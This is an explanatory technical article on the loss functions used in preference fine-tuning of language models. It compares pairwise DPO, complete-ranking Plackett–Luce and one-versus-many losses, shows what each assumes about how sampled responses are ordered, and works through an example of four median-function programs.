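# Pairwise, listwise and one-versus-many losses for preference fine-tuning, and what each assumes about the order of sampled responses

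## Background: from sampled responses to a training loss

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, when the model already writes fluent text and follows instructions to some degree. Developers sample several responses to the same prompt, collect judgements about which are better, and adjust the model so that the better ones become more probable relative to the worse ones. The judgements may come from people, a reward model (a separate network that outputs a quality score) or a verifier (an automatic check such as a unit test). In a labelled pair, the response labelled better is the preferred response and the other is the dispreferred response.

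The older method fits a reward model to human comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model towards high reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both steps with one loss on labelled pairs. DPO normally takes two responses at a time, but labels often cover more, such as four or eight. Several losses can reduce a judged group of responses to a single number for training to minimise, and they differ mainly in what they assume about the order of the responses.

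### One prompt, four answers

Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list, or `None` if the list is empty, and a developer samples four programs. Program A is correct. Program B is correct except that it crashes on an empty list. Program C handles the empty list but doesn't sort, so it uses whatever is in the middle of the unsorted list. Program D sorts but returns a single middle element even when the list's length is even, and it also crashes on an empty list. The developer runs three unit tests on each program and asks an annotator to mark each one out of five.

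| Program | Test `[3, 1, 2]` | Test `[4, 1, 3, 2]` | Test `[]` | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | 5 |
| B | pass | pass | fail | 4 |
| C | fail | fail | pass | 2 |
| D | pass | fail | fail | 2 |

The labels could have taken other forms. An annotator who sees only A and D supplies one comparison, A ≻ D (read "A beats D"). One who ranks all four might write A ≻ B ≻ D ≻ C. A developer who cares only about fully working code might record just a pass for A and a fail for each of the others.

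Real datasets mix these shapes. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labellers gave every response a quality rating from 1 to 7 and a series of yes-or-no marks, then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. *UltraFeedback* (Cui et al., 2023) collected four responses to each of 63,967 instructions, using four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 then scored the four responses together, from 1 to 5 on each of instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The resulting sixteen scores per instruction don't determine whether a truthful but unhelpful response belongs above a helpful but less truthful one. Averaging the four aspects, as Cui and colleagues did for one of their reward models, produces an order, but it assumes that a point of truthfulness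 is worth the same as a point of helpfulness.

### Kinds of order

A strict total order ranks one response above the other in every pair, with no ties or cycles. The ranking A ≻ B ≻ D ≻ C is one of the 24 strict total orders on four programs.

Responses in ranked layers (mathematically, a weak order) have a known order between layers but none within a layer. The marks 5, 4, 2, 2 put A on top, B below it, and C and D together at the bottom. The all-or-nothing version of the tests gives two layers, with A on top and B, C and D together below it.

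A partial order is a consistent set of comparisons that may leave some pairs unranked. The full test results give a partial order under a rule that Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) use for this kind of data in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*. Under this rule, one response beats another if it passes every test that the other passes and at least one more. So A beats all three others, and B beats D. Program C passes a test that B and D both fail, and each of them passes a test that C fails, so the rule leaves C unranked against both. No arrangement into layers can represent this order, because C would have to share a layer with both B and D, while B has to be in a higher layer than D.

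That leaves two kinds of pair without a winner. In a tie, the annotator looked at C and D and thought both deserved a 2. In an incomparable pair, the labels supply no order, either because nobody compared the two responses or because each is better in some respect. Treating an incomparable pair as a tie can introduce errors, because the lack of a known order doesn't show that the responses are equally good. If B and C were equally good, and C and D were too, then B and D would also have to be equally good, but the tests have shown that they are not. Yamashita and colleagues make this point with a similar trio of programs. Giving equal rewards to every incomparable pair erases an improvement that the tests had verified. In their method, an unordered pair supplies no training target and "does not require equal model scores".

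The two are easy to mix up because datasets often store them the same way. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged their labellers to enter ties between responses of similar quality, then dropped the ties before training the reward model, so those pairs were treated as if nobody had compared them. This wastes a judgement, but does less harm than breaking the tie at random would. The group {B, C, D} in the all-or-nothing labels has the opposite problem, because it looks like a three-way tie even though B is plainly better than D.

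### Deriving the DPO loss

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model in training gives to the response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the probability under a frozen reference model, usually the model as it was before preference fine-tuning. Let $r(x,y)$ be the unknown reward behind the judgements. For a fixed prompt, the derivation starts from the goal that reinforcement learning already had:

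$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term increases with the average reward, and the second penalizes drift from the reference model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The constant $\beta>0$ sets the strength of the penalty.

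This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y} e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting the definition of $\pi_r$ into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi=\pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ maximizes the objective for the reward $r$. But the formula is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write.

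Rafailov and colleagues ran it backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its own optimal model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_r(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term, computed with the model in training, is the implicit reward:

$$s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

This is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the two probabilities. It is positive for responses that training has made more probable than under the reference model, and negative for those it has made less probable.

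The last ingredient is a model of how rewards lead to labels. The Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry's formal treatment in 1952, makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

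Substitute the rearranged reward for both responses. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels. What remains contains only quantities that a computer can evaluate. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the dispreferred one, the negative log of the probability of the observed label is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

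Training averages this loss over the dataset. At the start, the trained model is normally a copy of the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and each pair contributes $\log 2\approx0.693$. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and training then doubles the probability of program A and halves that of program D. Their implicit rewards differ by $0.1\times\log 4\approx0.139$, the predicted chance that A beats D rises from 0.5 to about 0.535, and the loss for this pair falls to about 0.626.

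Implicit rewards are measured relative to the reference model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a model can order a pair correctly by these rewards and still be more likely to write the dispreferred response. The loss can even improve while both responses become less likely.

### From two responses to a ranking

The Plackett–Luce model extends the same idea to a list. It builds a ranking from the top: choose a winner from all $K$ responses with probability proportional to its exponentiated score, remove it, choose again from those left, and so on. Writing $s_k$ for the score of the response in position $k$, the probability of the whole ranking is

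$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_j}}$$

With $K=2$ the product has one factor, $e^{s_1}/(e^{s_1}+e^{s_2})$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the four programs have scores of 2 for A, 1 for B, 0 for D and −1 for C, the ranking A ≻ B ≻ D ≻ C has probability 0.644 × 0.665 × 0.731, or about 0.31. This is the most probable of the 24 possible rankings.

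Fang and colleagues describe the Plackett–Luce model in an equivalent way. If we add independent noise from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, to every score and then sort the results, the sorted lists follow the model exactly.

Adding 10 to all four scores multiplies every numerator and every denominator by $e^{10}$, so no probability changes. The same holds for any constant in both models, and the constant can differ between prompts. A longer list gives more information about the gaps between responses but none about their absolute scale, so four excellent programs and four terrible ones with the same gaps produce rankings with the same probabilities. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that this shared shift is the only freedom left when comparisons connect the items. If no chain of comparisons links two responses, the gap between them is also undetermined.

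Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards differing only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal model, so the choice of that function doesn't matter for training. The implicit reward does have a definite offset for each prompt, but this comes from the requirement that the trained model's probabilities sum to one, not from the labels. Ouyang and colleagues' separate reward model had the same freedom, which they removed by adding a constant so that responses written by their labellers scored zero on average.

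### An order is one assumption, a choice model is another

The phrase "the preferences are rankable" often covers two different claims. One is that the labels form a certain kind of order, such as a strict total order or a set of layers. The other is that noisy choices follow a certain probability model, such as Bradley–Terry. Noise matters in practice. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

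Annotators' preferences can follow a consistent order and still violate the choice model. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to D 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1 for each pair. Under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply, so annotators should prefer A to D with odds of 81 to 1, or about 98.8% of the time. If they actually prefer A to D 92% of the time, the order A ≻ B ≻ D still holds, but no set of scores can reproduce all three percentages. Wills and colleagues give a general test, in which Bradley–Terry holds exactly when the log-odds of A over B, B over D, and D over A sum to zero for every three responses. If any sum is nonzero, a larger network doesn't help. Switching to full rankings doesn't help either, because Plackett–Luce implies Bradley–Terry for every pair in the list.

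Different choice models can also fit the same scores and the same order. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) suppose that each response has a fixed true value and that each annotator adds a personal bias. If the difference between two biases has a logistic distribution, this gives the Bradley–Terry model, in which a response one unit better wins 73% of the time. If the distribution is standard Gaussian, it gives Thurstone's older model, in which the same response wins 84% of the time. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used only to pick out good responses needs the right order but not the right percentages.

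Bradley–Terry implies an order among the hidden scores, but the labels drawn from it can be inconsistent. If three responses are equally good and annotators compare each pair once, the three labels form a cycle a quarter of the time, so one cycle in a dataset does not refute the model. A cycle in the underlying probabilities does, as Fang and colleagues note with rock–paper–scissors, where no set of scores works. With verifier labels, a deterministic test puts A above D every time, so the order may be exact even though the noisy choice assumed in the formulas never took place.

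### Four ways to use the labels

Given labels on a group such as A, B, C and D, developers have four main options.

- They can cut the labels into pairs and apply the DPO loss to every pair (the all-pairs loss) or to just one (the single-pair loss), as in the version of UltraFeedback that *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) describes, which keeps the highest-scored response and a random one of the other three.
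- They can read the labels as one full ranking and minimise the negative log of its Plackett–Luce probability, the complete-ranking loss, in which, as *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) shows, the $Z(x)$ term cancels at every stage.
- They can set one preferred response against all the others at once, leaving the others unranked as *STAIF* (2026) does, and minimise the negative log of the preferred response's share of the exponentiated scores, the one-versus-many softmax loss.
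- They can keep only the comparisons that the labels support and add up the probabilities of all complete rankings that agree with them, the partial-order likelihood, which Yamashita and colleagues apply to test results and Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, take as their starting point for sets of preferred and dispreferred items.

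## The case for comparing responses in pairs

The unit tests on the four programs support four comparisons: A ≻ B, A ≻ C, A ≻ D and B ≻ D. A pairwise loss can use them as they stand, with one DPO term for each. Writing $s_A$ for the implicit reward of program A, and so on, the loss for this prompt is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\tfrac14\big[\log\sigma(s_A-s_B)+\log\sigma(s_A-s_C)+\log\sigma(s_A-s_D)+\log\sigma(s_B-s_D)\big]$$

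The developer doesn't have to invent a result for C against B or D. If the second test turns out to be faulty, B and D become tied, so the developer deletes the last term and keeps the other three. If the label is only doubtful, the developer gives that term less weight instead. The complete-ranking loss is harder to edit. For the ranking A ≻ B ≻ D ≻ C, its second factor compares B with D and C together, so there is no separate term for B against C to remove.

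Pairwise losses can also make use of ties. *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's report on a model that answers questions by browsing the web, treats a tie as half a win for each response. The loss for a tied pair is then lowest when the two responses get equal scores.

Many preference labels are pairwise from the start. For *Ministral 3* (2026), a family of small models, Mistral trained a reward model that takes a conversation and two candidate responses and predicts which response people would prefer. That prediction can be used directly as a label for the DPO loss. A developer who wanted to rank eight responses with such a model would have to compare many pairs and then reconcile the results.

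### Which pairs to use

Given the ranking A ≻ B ≻ D ≻ C, a developer can choose pairs in several ways.

| Choice | Comparisons used | Number for $K$ responses |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | any one of the six | 1 |
| Best against a random other | A ≻ B, A ≻ D or A ≻ C | 1 |
| Best against worst | A ≻ C | 1 |
| Adjacent pairs | A ≻ B, B ≻ D, D ≻ C | $K-1$ |
| All pairs | all six | $K(K-1)/2$ |

If the developer draws a new random pair of responses each time a prompt comes up, the gradient is noisier than for the mean loss over all pairs, but the same on average. If the dataset contains only one fixed pair per prompt, the model never trains on the other comparisons.

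The best and worst responses differ most in quality, so a pair made from them is the least likely to be labeled backwards. But a judge's errors are also concentrated at the top and bottom of a scored list, since a response can rank first partly because the judge overrated it.

Using only adjacent pairs reduces the number of comparisons, and if the ranking is correct, these pairs imply all the others. But they are also the hardest to judge. Here they include D ≻ C, which neither the marks nor the tests support. Fitting only adjacent pairs from Plackett–Luce rankings can also give the wrong scores, even with unlimited data.

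Using all pairs avoids having to choose which ones to compare. Some ranking losses, such as LambdaLoss, also weight each pair by its effect on the whole list.

Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *GroupDPO*, compared three of these options on the same prompts. A reward model scored responses from many models, and the top half of each group became preferred and the bottom half dispreferred. All-pairs training used every preferred–dispreferred combination, which is 64 pairs for a group of 16. Every version included an extra term that directly raises the probability of preferred responses. These are the average benchmark scores:

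| Model trained | Random pair | Best against worst | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.8 | 31.7 | 31.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 48.5 | 50.5 | 52.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 56.5 | 58.4 | 59.6 |

For the two larger models, choosing the most extreme pair gave more than half of the gain from using all pairs. For the smallest model, the random pair did best.

*MPPO* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite for Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical problems, training on the best response and a random other gave a win rate of 19.1% against a fixed GPT-4 baseline, while training on all pairs gave 14.6%. This result may not carry over to DPO, because MPPO replaces DPO's implicit reward with the geometric mean of the model's token probabilities. That score lies between 0 and 1, so the scores of two responses can't differ by more than 1, and the predicted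 chance that one beats the other can't exceed 73%. Every pair therefore continues to affect training, however well the model already separates the two responses.

Using all pairs need not take much computation. The model can score each of the 16 responses once and reuse the scores in all 64 pairs, whereas storing the pairs as separate examples makes it process 128 responses. Comparing the scores adds little computation. Memory is the harder constraint, because a simple implementation holds the intermediate results for the whole group at once. Leng and colleagues avoid this by first scoring all the responses to find how strongly the loss pushes each score up or down, then training on each response separately with those strengths held fixed. This gives the same gradient, and memory use hardly grows with the size of the group.

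### How InstructGPT used rankings

All-pairs training on language-model responses is older than DPO. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers for rankings to collect comparisons quickly. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

When they shuffled these pairs into one large dataset, their reward model overfitted after a single pass. The pairs weren't separate pieces of evidence. Each response appeared in $K-1$ of them, so with nine responses the model could receive eight separate updates on the same text. Ouyang and colleagues therefore kept all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged their losses:

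$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{y_w\succ y_l}\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score, and $\binom{K}{2}=K(K-1)/2$ is the number of pairs. The change stopped the overfitting and improved accuracy on held-out comparisons, and the reward model had to process each response only once. Replacing $r_\theta$ with the implicit reward gives the all-pairs DPO loss.

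The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that without averaging the loss over each prompt's pairs, prompts with more responses would dominate training. A prompt with nine responses (36 pairs) would count six times as much as one with four (6 pairs).

Xie and colleagues describe this procedure as drawing a random pair from each group, but InstructGPT's reward model was trained on all the pairs. InstructGPT used the rankings only to produce these pairs, and its loss did not model the order as a whole.

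### What happens when the labels form a cycle

No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce a cycle, but a pairwise loss will still fit scores to one.

Suppose the prompt asks for a bedtime story, and an annotator compares three responses. She prefers A to B for its plot, B to C for its jokes, and C to A because it is shorter. With equal weights, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(s_A-s_B)-\log\sigma(s_B-s_C)-\log\sigma(s_C-s_A)$$

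To find the minimum, differentiate with respect to each score. For A and B this gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s_A}=\sigma(s_A-s_B)-\sigma(s_C-s_A),\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s_B}=\sigma(s_B-s_C)-\sigma(s_A-s_B)$$

Both derivatives are zero at the minimum. Since $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, the gaps $s_A-s_B$, $s_B-s_C$ and $s_C-s_A$ must be equal. They also add up to zero, because each score appears once with a plus and once with a minus. So each gap is zero and the three scores are the same. The loss is convex in the scores, so this is the lowest point, with a value of $3\log2\approx2.08$.

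The loss is higher when the scores satisfy two of the three labels. With scores of 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C, the first two terms fall to 0.31 each, but the third rises to 2.13, for a total of 2.75.

DPO normally starts at this point, with every implicit reward at zero. If the first batch contains all three pairs, their gradients cancel and the model learns nothing from them. The result is the same if 90% of annotators agree with each label in the cycle, and the fitted model then predicts 50% for every pair instead of 90%.

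When the labels have unequal weights, minimising the loss can produce an order that contradicts more of them than necessary. If the dataset contains A ≻ B twice and the other two labels once each, the minimum puts A about 0.84 above B, with C halfway between them. This order, A ≻ C ≻ B, contradicts two of the three distinct labels, while A ≻ B ≻ C would contradict only one. The loss penalises errors by their size rather than their number, and here two small errors add less to the loss than one large one.

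Deleting a doubtful pair leaves the other terms in the loss unchanged, but it can still change the best-fitting scores, because the comparisons share those scores. For example, deleting C ≻ A from the original cycle changes the best-fitting scores from a three-way tie to the order A ≻ B ≻ C.

### How recent models choose their pairs

Several openly documented recipes from 2025 and 2026 still train on one preferred and one dispreferred response at a time. The stated reasons are mostly about which two responses to pick, so the popularity of pairs is weak evidence that they are better than larger groups.

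Tülu 3, a 2024 recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, collected responses from a varied pool of models and used a language model to judge them, much as UltraFeedback did. *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute's report on a later model family, describes updating this pipeline with stronger generators and a newer judge. The update brought no improvement, with average scores on nine benchmarks of 55.4 for the new pairs and 55.5 for the older data. The Olmo team suspected that nearly all the responses had become good, which left too little contrast within each pair. Including weak models' responses in every group of responses raised the average to 56.3, and always using the worst response as the dispreferred one raised it to 57.4.

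The team also built pairs without a judge, using Qwen3 32B to write the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B to write the dispreferred one. The idea comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, in which Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that the difference between two responses matters more than the quality of either. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on pairs whose preferred responses came from a 3-billion-parameter model, and it scored 0.4 points higher on average than the version trained on Tülu 3's own preference data.

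One of the best arguments for a pairwise loss is that a developer needs only a better response, not an excellent one. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, training the model to imitate Qwen3 32B's responses made it worse, but training it to prefer the same kind of responses over those of Qwen3 0.6B helped. In the 32-billion-parameter version, DPO raised the score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench from 75.8 to 81.9, though the score on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, fell from 83.9 to 80.6.

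Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found a weakness in this method. If the same model always writes the preferred response, then any habit of that model predicts the label. Let $p_c$ be the share of the stronger model's responses with some stylistic feature, and $p_r$ the share for the weaker model. Someone who sees only that feature can pick out the preferred response with accuracy

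$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the stronger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the weaker one in 30%, guessing the preferred response from bullet points alone is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce that percentage.

In experiments by Curci and colleagues, judged pairs from many models raised the average score of a small Olmo 2 model by 4.8 points, from 38.75. Pairs from two fixed models, without a judge, lowered it by 0.14 points on average. In one of these datasets, the preferred response was the longer one 82% of the time. Drawing responses from nine models, also without a judge, helped three of the four models tested, but the gains were well below those from judged data. The evidence that stylistic differences between responses caused the poor results is indirect, because Curci and colleagues didn't remove those differences.

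The Olmo team's results were more favourable. Fixed-model pairs alone averaged 57.6, and combining them with judged pairs raised the average to 60.4. The team also limited the length difference within chat and multi-turn pairs to 100 tokens, because both their judge and their larger model favoured long responses.

Other developers choose pairs by score. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), a judge scored each model's own responses, and the developers used the highest-scored response as the preferred one and the lowest-scored as the dispreferred one. They kept a helpfulness pair only if the best response scored above 6 and the gap was at least 2 points, and they removed pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. If several responses tied for the lowest score, they could use two of them. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a data-preparation toolkit, drops a pair if the dispreferred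 response also passes its quality threshold.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026), which describes training models to report behaviours they have learned, uses more than one pair but not all of them. It lists every pair with a preferred score of at least 7 and a gap of at least 2, takes one pair from each combination of scores, and fills the remaining places at random. This keeps the most common score combinations from crowding out the rest.

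*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) argues for comparing responses in pairs because open-ended writing rarely has a single best answer. The model's developers therefore chose to teach it relative quality rather than have it imitate one reference text. They built more than 100,000 pairs. A reward model scored the writing samples, and people constructed and labeled the instruction-following pairs.

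Mistral samples only two responses per prompt, so it doesn't have to choose which pair to compare. For both *Ministral 3* and the speech model in *Voxtral* (2025), the model in training wrote the two responses and a reward model ranked them. In both cases this worked better than DPO on a fixed dataset. *Ministral 3* adds that fresh samples help correct faults such as responses that never end, which a model can learn to avoid only if its own samples contain them. With two responses and a clear winner, the pairwise, complete-ranking and one-versus-many losses are the same.

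## The case for learning a complete ranking

The losses start to differ when there are three or more responses. An annotator who writes A ≻ B ≻ D ≻ C has made one joint judgement about four programs, but the all-pairs loss treats it as six separate comparisons. These comparisons depend on each other, because a ranking that puts A above B and B above D must also put A above D.

The difference is easiest to see at the start of training, when every implicit reward is zero. The model behind the all-pairs loss then gives each of the six comparisons a probability of 1/2 either way, so each of the 64 possible sets of results has a probability of 1/64. Only 24 of these sets are rankings. The other 40 contain cycles, so the model puts 62.5% of its probability on results that no ranking can produce. Plackett–Luce gives each ranking a probability of 1/24 and cycles a probability of zero.

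Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) argue in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* that a ranking makes better use of the same data than pairs do, because it gives a joint likelihood. Pairs give a composite likelihood, which multiplies the probabilities of overlapping comparisons as if they were independent.

How much better depends on the length of the list. If the rankings really follow Plackett–Luce, the all-pairs loss still leads to the right scores, because every pair in such a ranking follows Bradley–Terry. It just needs more data. Suppose $K$ responses are equally good and many annotators rank them. With $H_K=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1K$, the variance of an estimated gap between two responses is proportional to

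$$\frac{4(K+1)}{3K}\ \text{ for all pairs},\qquad \frac{K-1}{K-H_K}\ \text{ for complete rankings}$$

For two responses, both expressions equal 2. For four, they are 1.67 and 1.57, so the all-pairs loss needs about 6.5% more rankings to reach the same precision. For eight, it needs 13% more, and for very long lists, a third more. Training a language model differs from estimating a few fixed scores, but these figures suggest the statistical gain is modest for lists of the usual length.

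### A chain of choices

For the ranking A ≻ B ≻ D ≻ C, the complete-ranking loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}+e^{s_D}+e^{s_C}}-\log\frac{e^{s_B}}{e^{s_B}+e^{s_D}+e^{s_C}}-\log\frac{e^{s_D}}{e^{s_D}+e^{s_C}}$$

Each term is a softmax choice among the remaining responses. The first term alone is the one-versus-many softmax loss, and the last is an ordinary DPO loss on D and C. The table gives the loss at each stage for three sets of scores, listed in the order A, B, D, C.

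| Stage | Scores 0, 0, 0, 0 | Scores 2, 1, 0, −1 | Scores 2, 1, 3, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen from all four | 1.39 | 0.44 | 1.42 |
| B chosen from B, D, C | 1.10 | 0.41 | 2.14 |
| D chosen from D, C | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Total | 3.18 | 1.16 | 3.58 |

In the last column, the model overrates D. This raises the loss at the first two stages, where D should have lost, because D's score is in both denominators. The loss at the third stage falls slightly, since D belongs above C in this ranking.

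### From web search to language models

The idea comes from learning to rank, the branch of machine learning that orders search results. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to Rank*, argued that search engines produce ranked lists, so training should use whole lists as examples. Their method, ListNet, converts both the labels and the model's scores into probability distributions over rankings, then minimises the cross-entropy between the two. A list of eight has 40,320 possible rankings, so in practice ListNet compares only each item's probability of coming first.

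ListMLE, from *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2008), avoids the sum over rankings by maximising the Plackett–Luce probability of the one ranking in the data, which takes time proportional to the length of the list. Xia and colleagues showed that the loss is convex in the scores and that, with unlimited data, it leads to the most probable ranking, provided the ranking probabilities themselves respect a consistent order. In a test on artificial lists of 15 items, ListMLE put 92% of the lists in exactly the right order. ListNet did so for between 77% and 92%, depending on how the experimenters turned positions into label scores.

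Rafailov and colleagues applied the same loss to language models in an appendix to the DPO paper, using the implicit reward as the score. They ran no experiments with it.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, reached it by another route. They started from one preferred response against all the others, removed that response, and repeated the contrast on the rest of the list. Only then did they notice the match with Plackett–Luce. Their method, PRO, differs from Plackett–Luce DPO in its score, which is the average log-probability per token with no reference model:

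$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRO}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{p_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{p_j}}\;+\;\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}},\qquad p_k=\frac{1}{|y_k|}\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)$$

Here $|y_k|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ directly raises the probability of the top response. PRO can also scale each score by the gap between two responses' rewards, so training pushes down a slightly worse response less than a much worse one.

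Song and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on human-labelled dialogues and measured the average reward of its responses. Training on the original pairs gave an average of 55.4 with PRO and 52.8 with DPO. But a complete-ranking loss on two responses is a pairwise loss, so this lead must come from PRO's other features. When they added a third response from ChatGPT to each list, PRO led 68.0 to 64.1, but when the third response came from Alpaca, a weaker model, DPO led slightly, 59.3 to 58.7.

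A better test of the chain is to remove every stage but the first. This lowered PRO's reward by only 0.6 points on the lists with Alpaca and 0.2 on those with ChatGPT. These lists had three responses, so only one stage was removed, and the effect could be larger for longer lists. Song and colleagues found that longer lists, of up to five responses, generally gave better results, especially when the extra responses were good or varied. However, they set $\lambda$ to $0.05(K-1)^2$, which rises from 0.05 for a pair to 0.8 for a list of five, so longer lists also put more weight on imitating the best response.

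### What the loss assumes

The complete-ranking loss requires a strict order of all the responses, so it cannot represent ties. In the running example, the annotator gave C and D the same mark, but the third term still requires one to be ranked above the other. Xia and colleagues had this problem with a medical search dataset that sorted documents into three grades of relevance. For each query, they randomly picked one ranking consistent with the grades. If the same ranking is used throughout training, the model learns to prefer some tied responses over others, even though no annotator expressed that preference.

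The loss also assumes that each choice depends only on the scores of the remaining responses. This implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that adding or removing a response doesn't change the odds between any two others. That condition implies a total order over everything being compared, as *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) points out for a reinforcement learning method that also needs it.

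Near-copies break this assumption. Suppose half of the annotators prefer A and half prefer B, and the group also contains B′, which is B with the variables renamed. Annotators who prefer A rank it first and the rest rank it last, with B and B′ in either order. A comes first half the time, but Plackett–Luce with equal scores predicts a third. Fitting the complete-ranking loss to these rankings gives A a score about 0.25 below the other two, so the fitted model predicts that A beats B only 44% of the time. The all-pairs loss gives three equal scores and the correct 50%. This matters for language models because several samples from one model can easily be near-copies.

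### Weighting pairs by their place in the list

A ranking also leaves out how far apart the responses are. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) compare a list with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 to one with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The all-pairs loss and the complete-ranking loss treat these lists identically, although the order in the second could easily be an accident.

Their method, LiPO-λ, applies LambdaLoss, a loss from web search, to the implicit reward. It adds up DPO losses over pairs, but gives each pair a weight:

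$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\Delta_{ij}\log\sigma(s_i-s_j),\qquad \Delta_{ij}=\big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

Here $\psi_i$ is the response's quality label, between 0 and 1, and $\tau_i$ is its position in the list sorted by the model's current scores. The weight is how much discounted cumulative gain (DCG) would change if the two responses swapped places. DCG measures ranking quality and gives more credit for putting good items near the top.

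Dividing the annotator's marks by five gives labels of 1 for A, 0.8 for B, and 0.4 for both C and D. Suppose the model currently ranks the programs D, A, B, C.

| Pair | Label factor | Position factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ D | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| B ≻ D | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| A ≻ C | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| A ≻ B | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| B ≻ C | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The model's worst mistake is ranking D first, and the two pairs that involve this mistake get 70% of the total weight. C and D have equal labels, so the loss has no term for that pair and the developer doesn't have to break the tie.

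LiPO-λ lies between the pairwise and listwise approaches. Each term compares only two responses, as in DPO, but its weight depends on their ranks in the whole list. If C's score rises enough to overtake B, the weights of other pairs change even if their own scores stay the same. Unlike the complete-ranking loss, LiPO-λ isn't derived from a probability model of how an annotator ranks responses.

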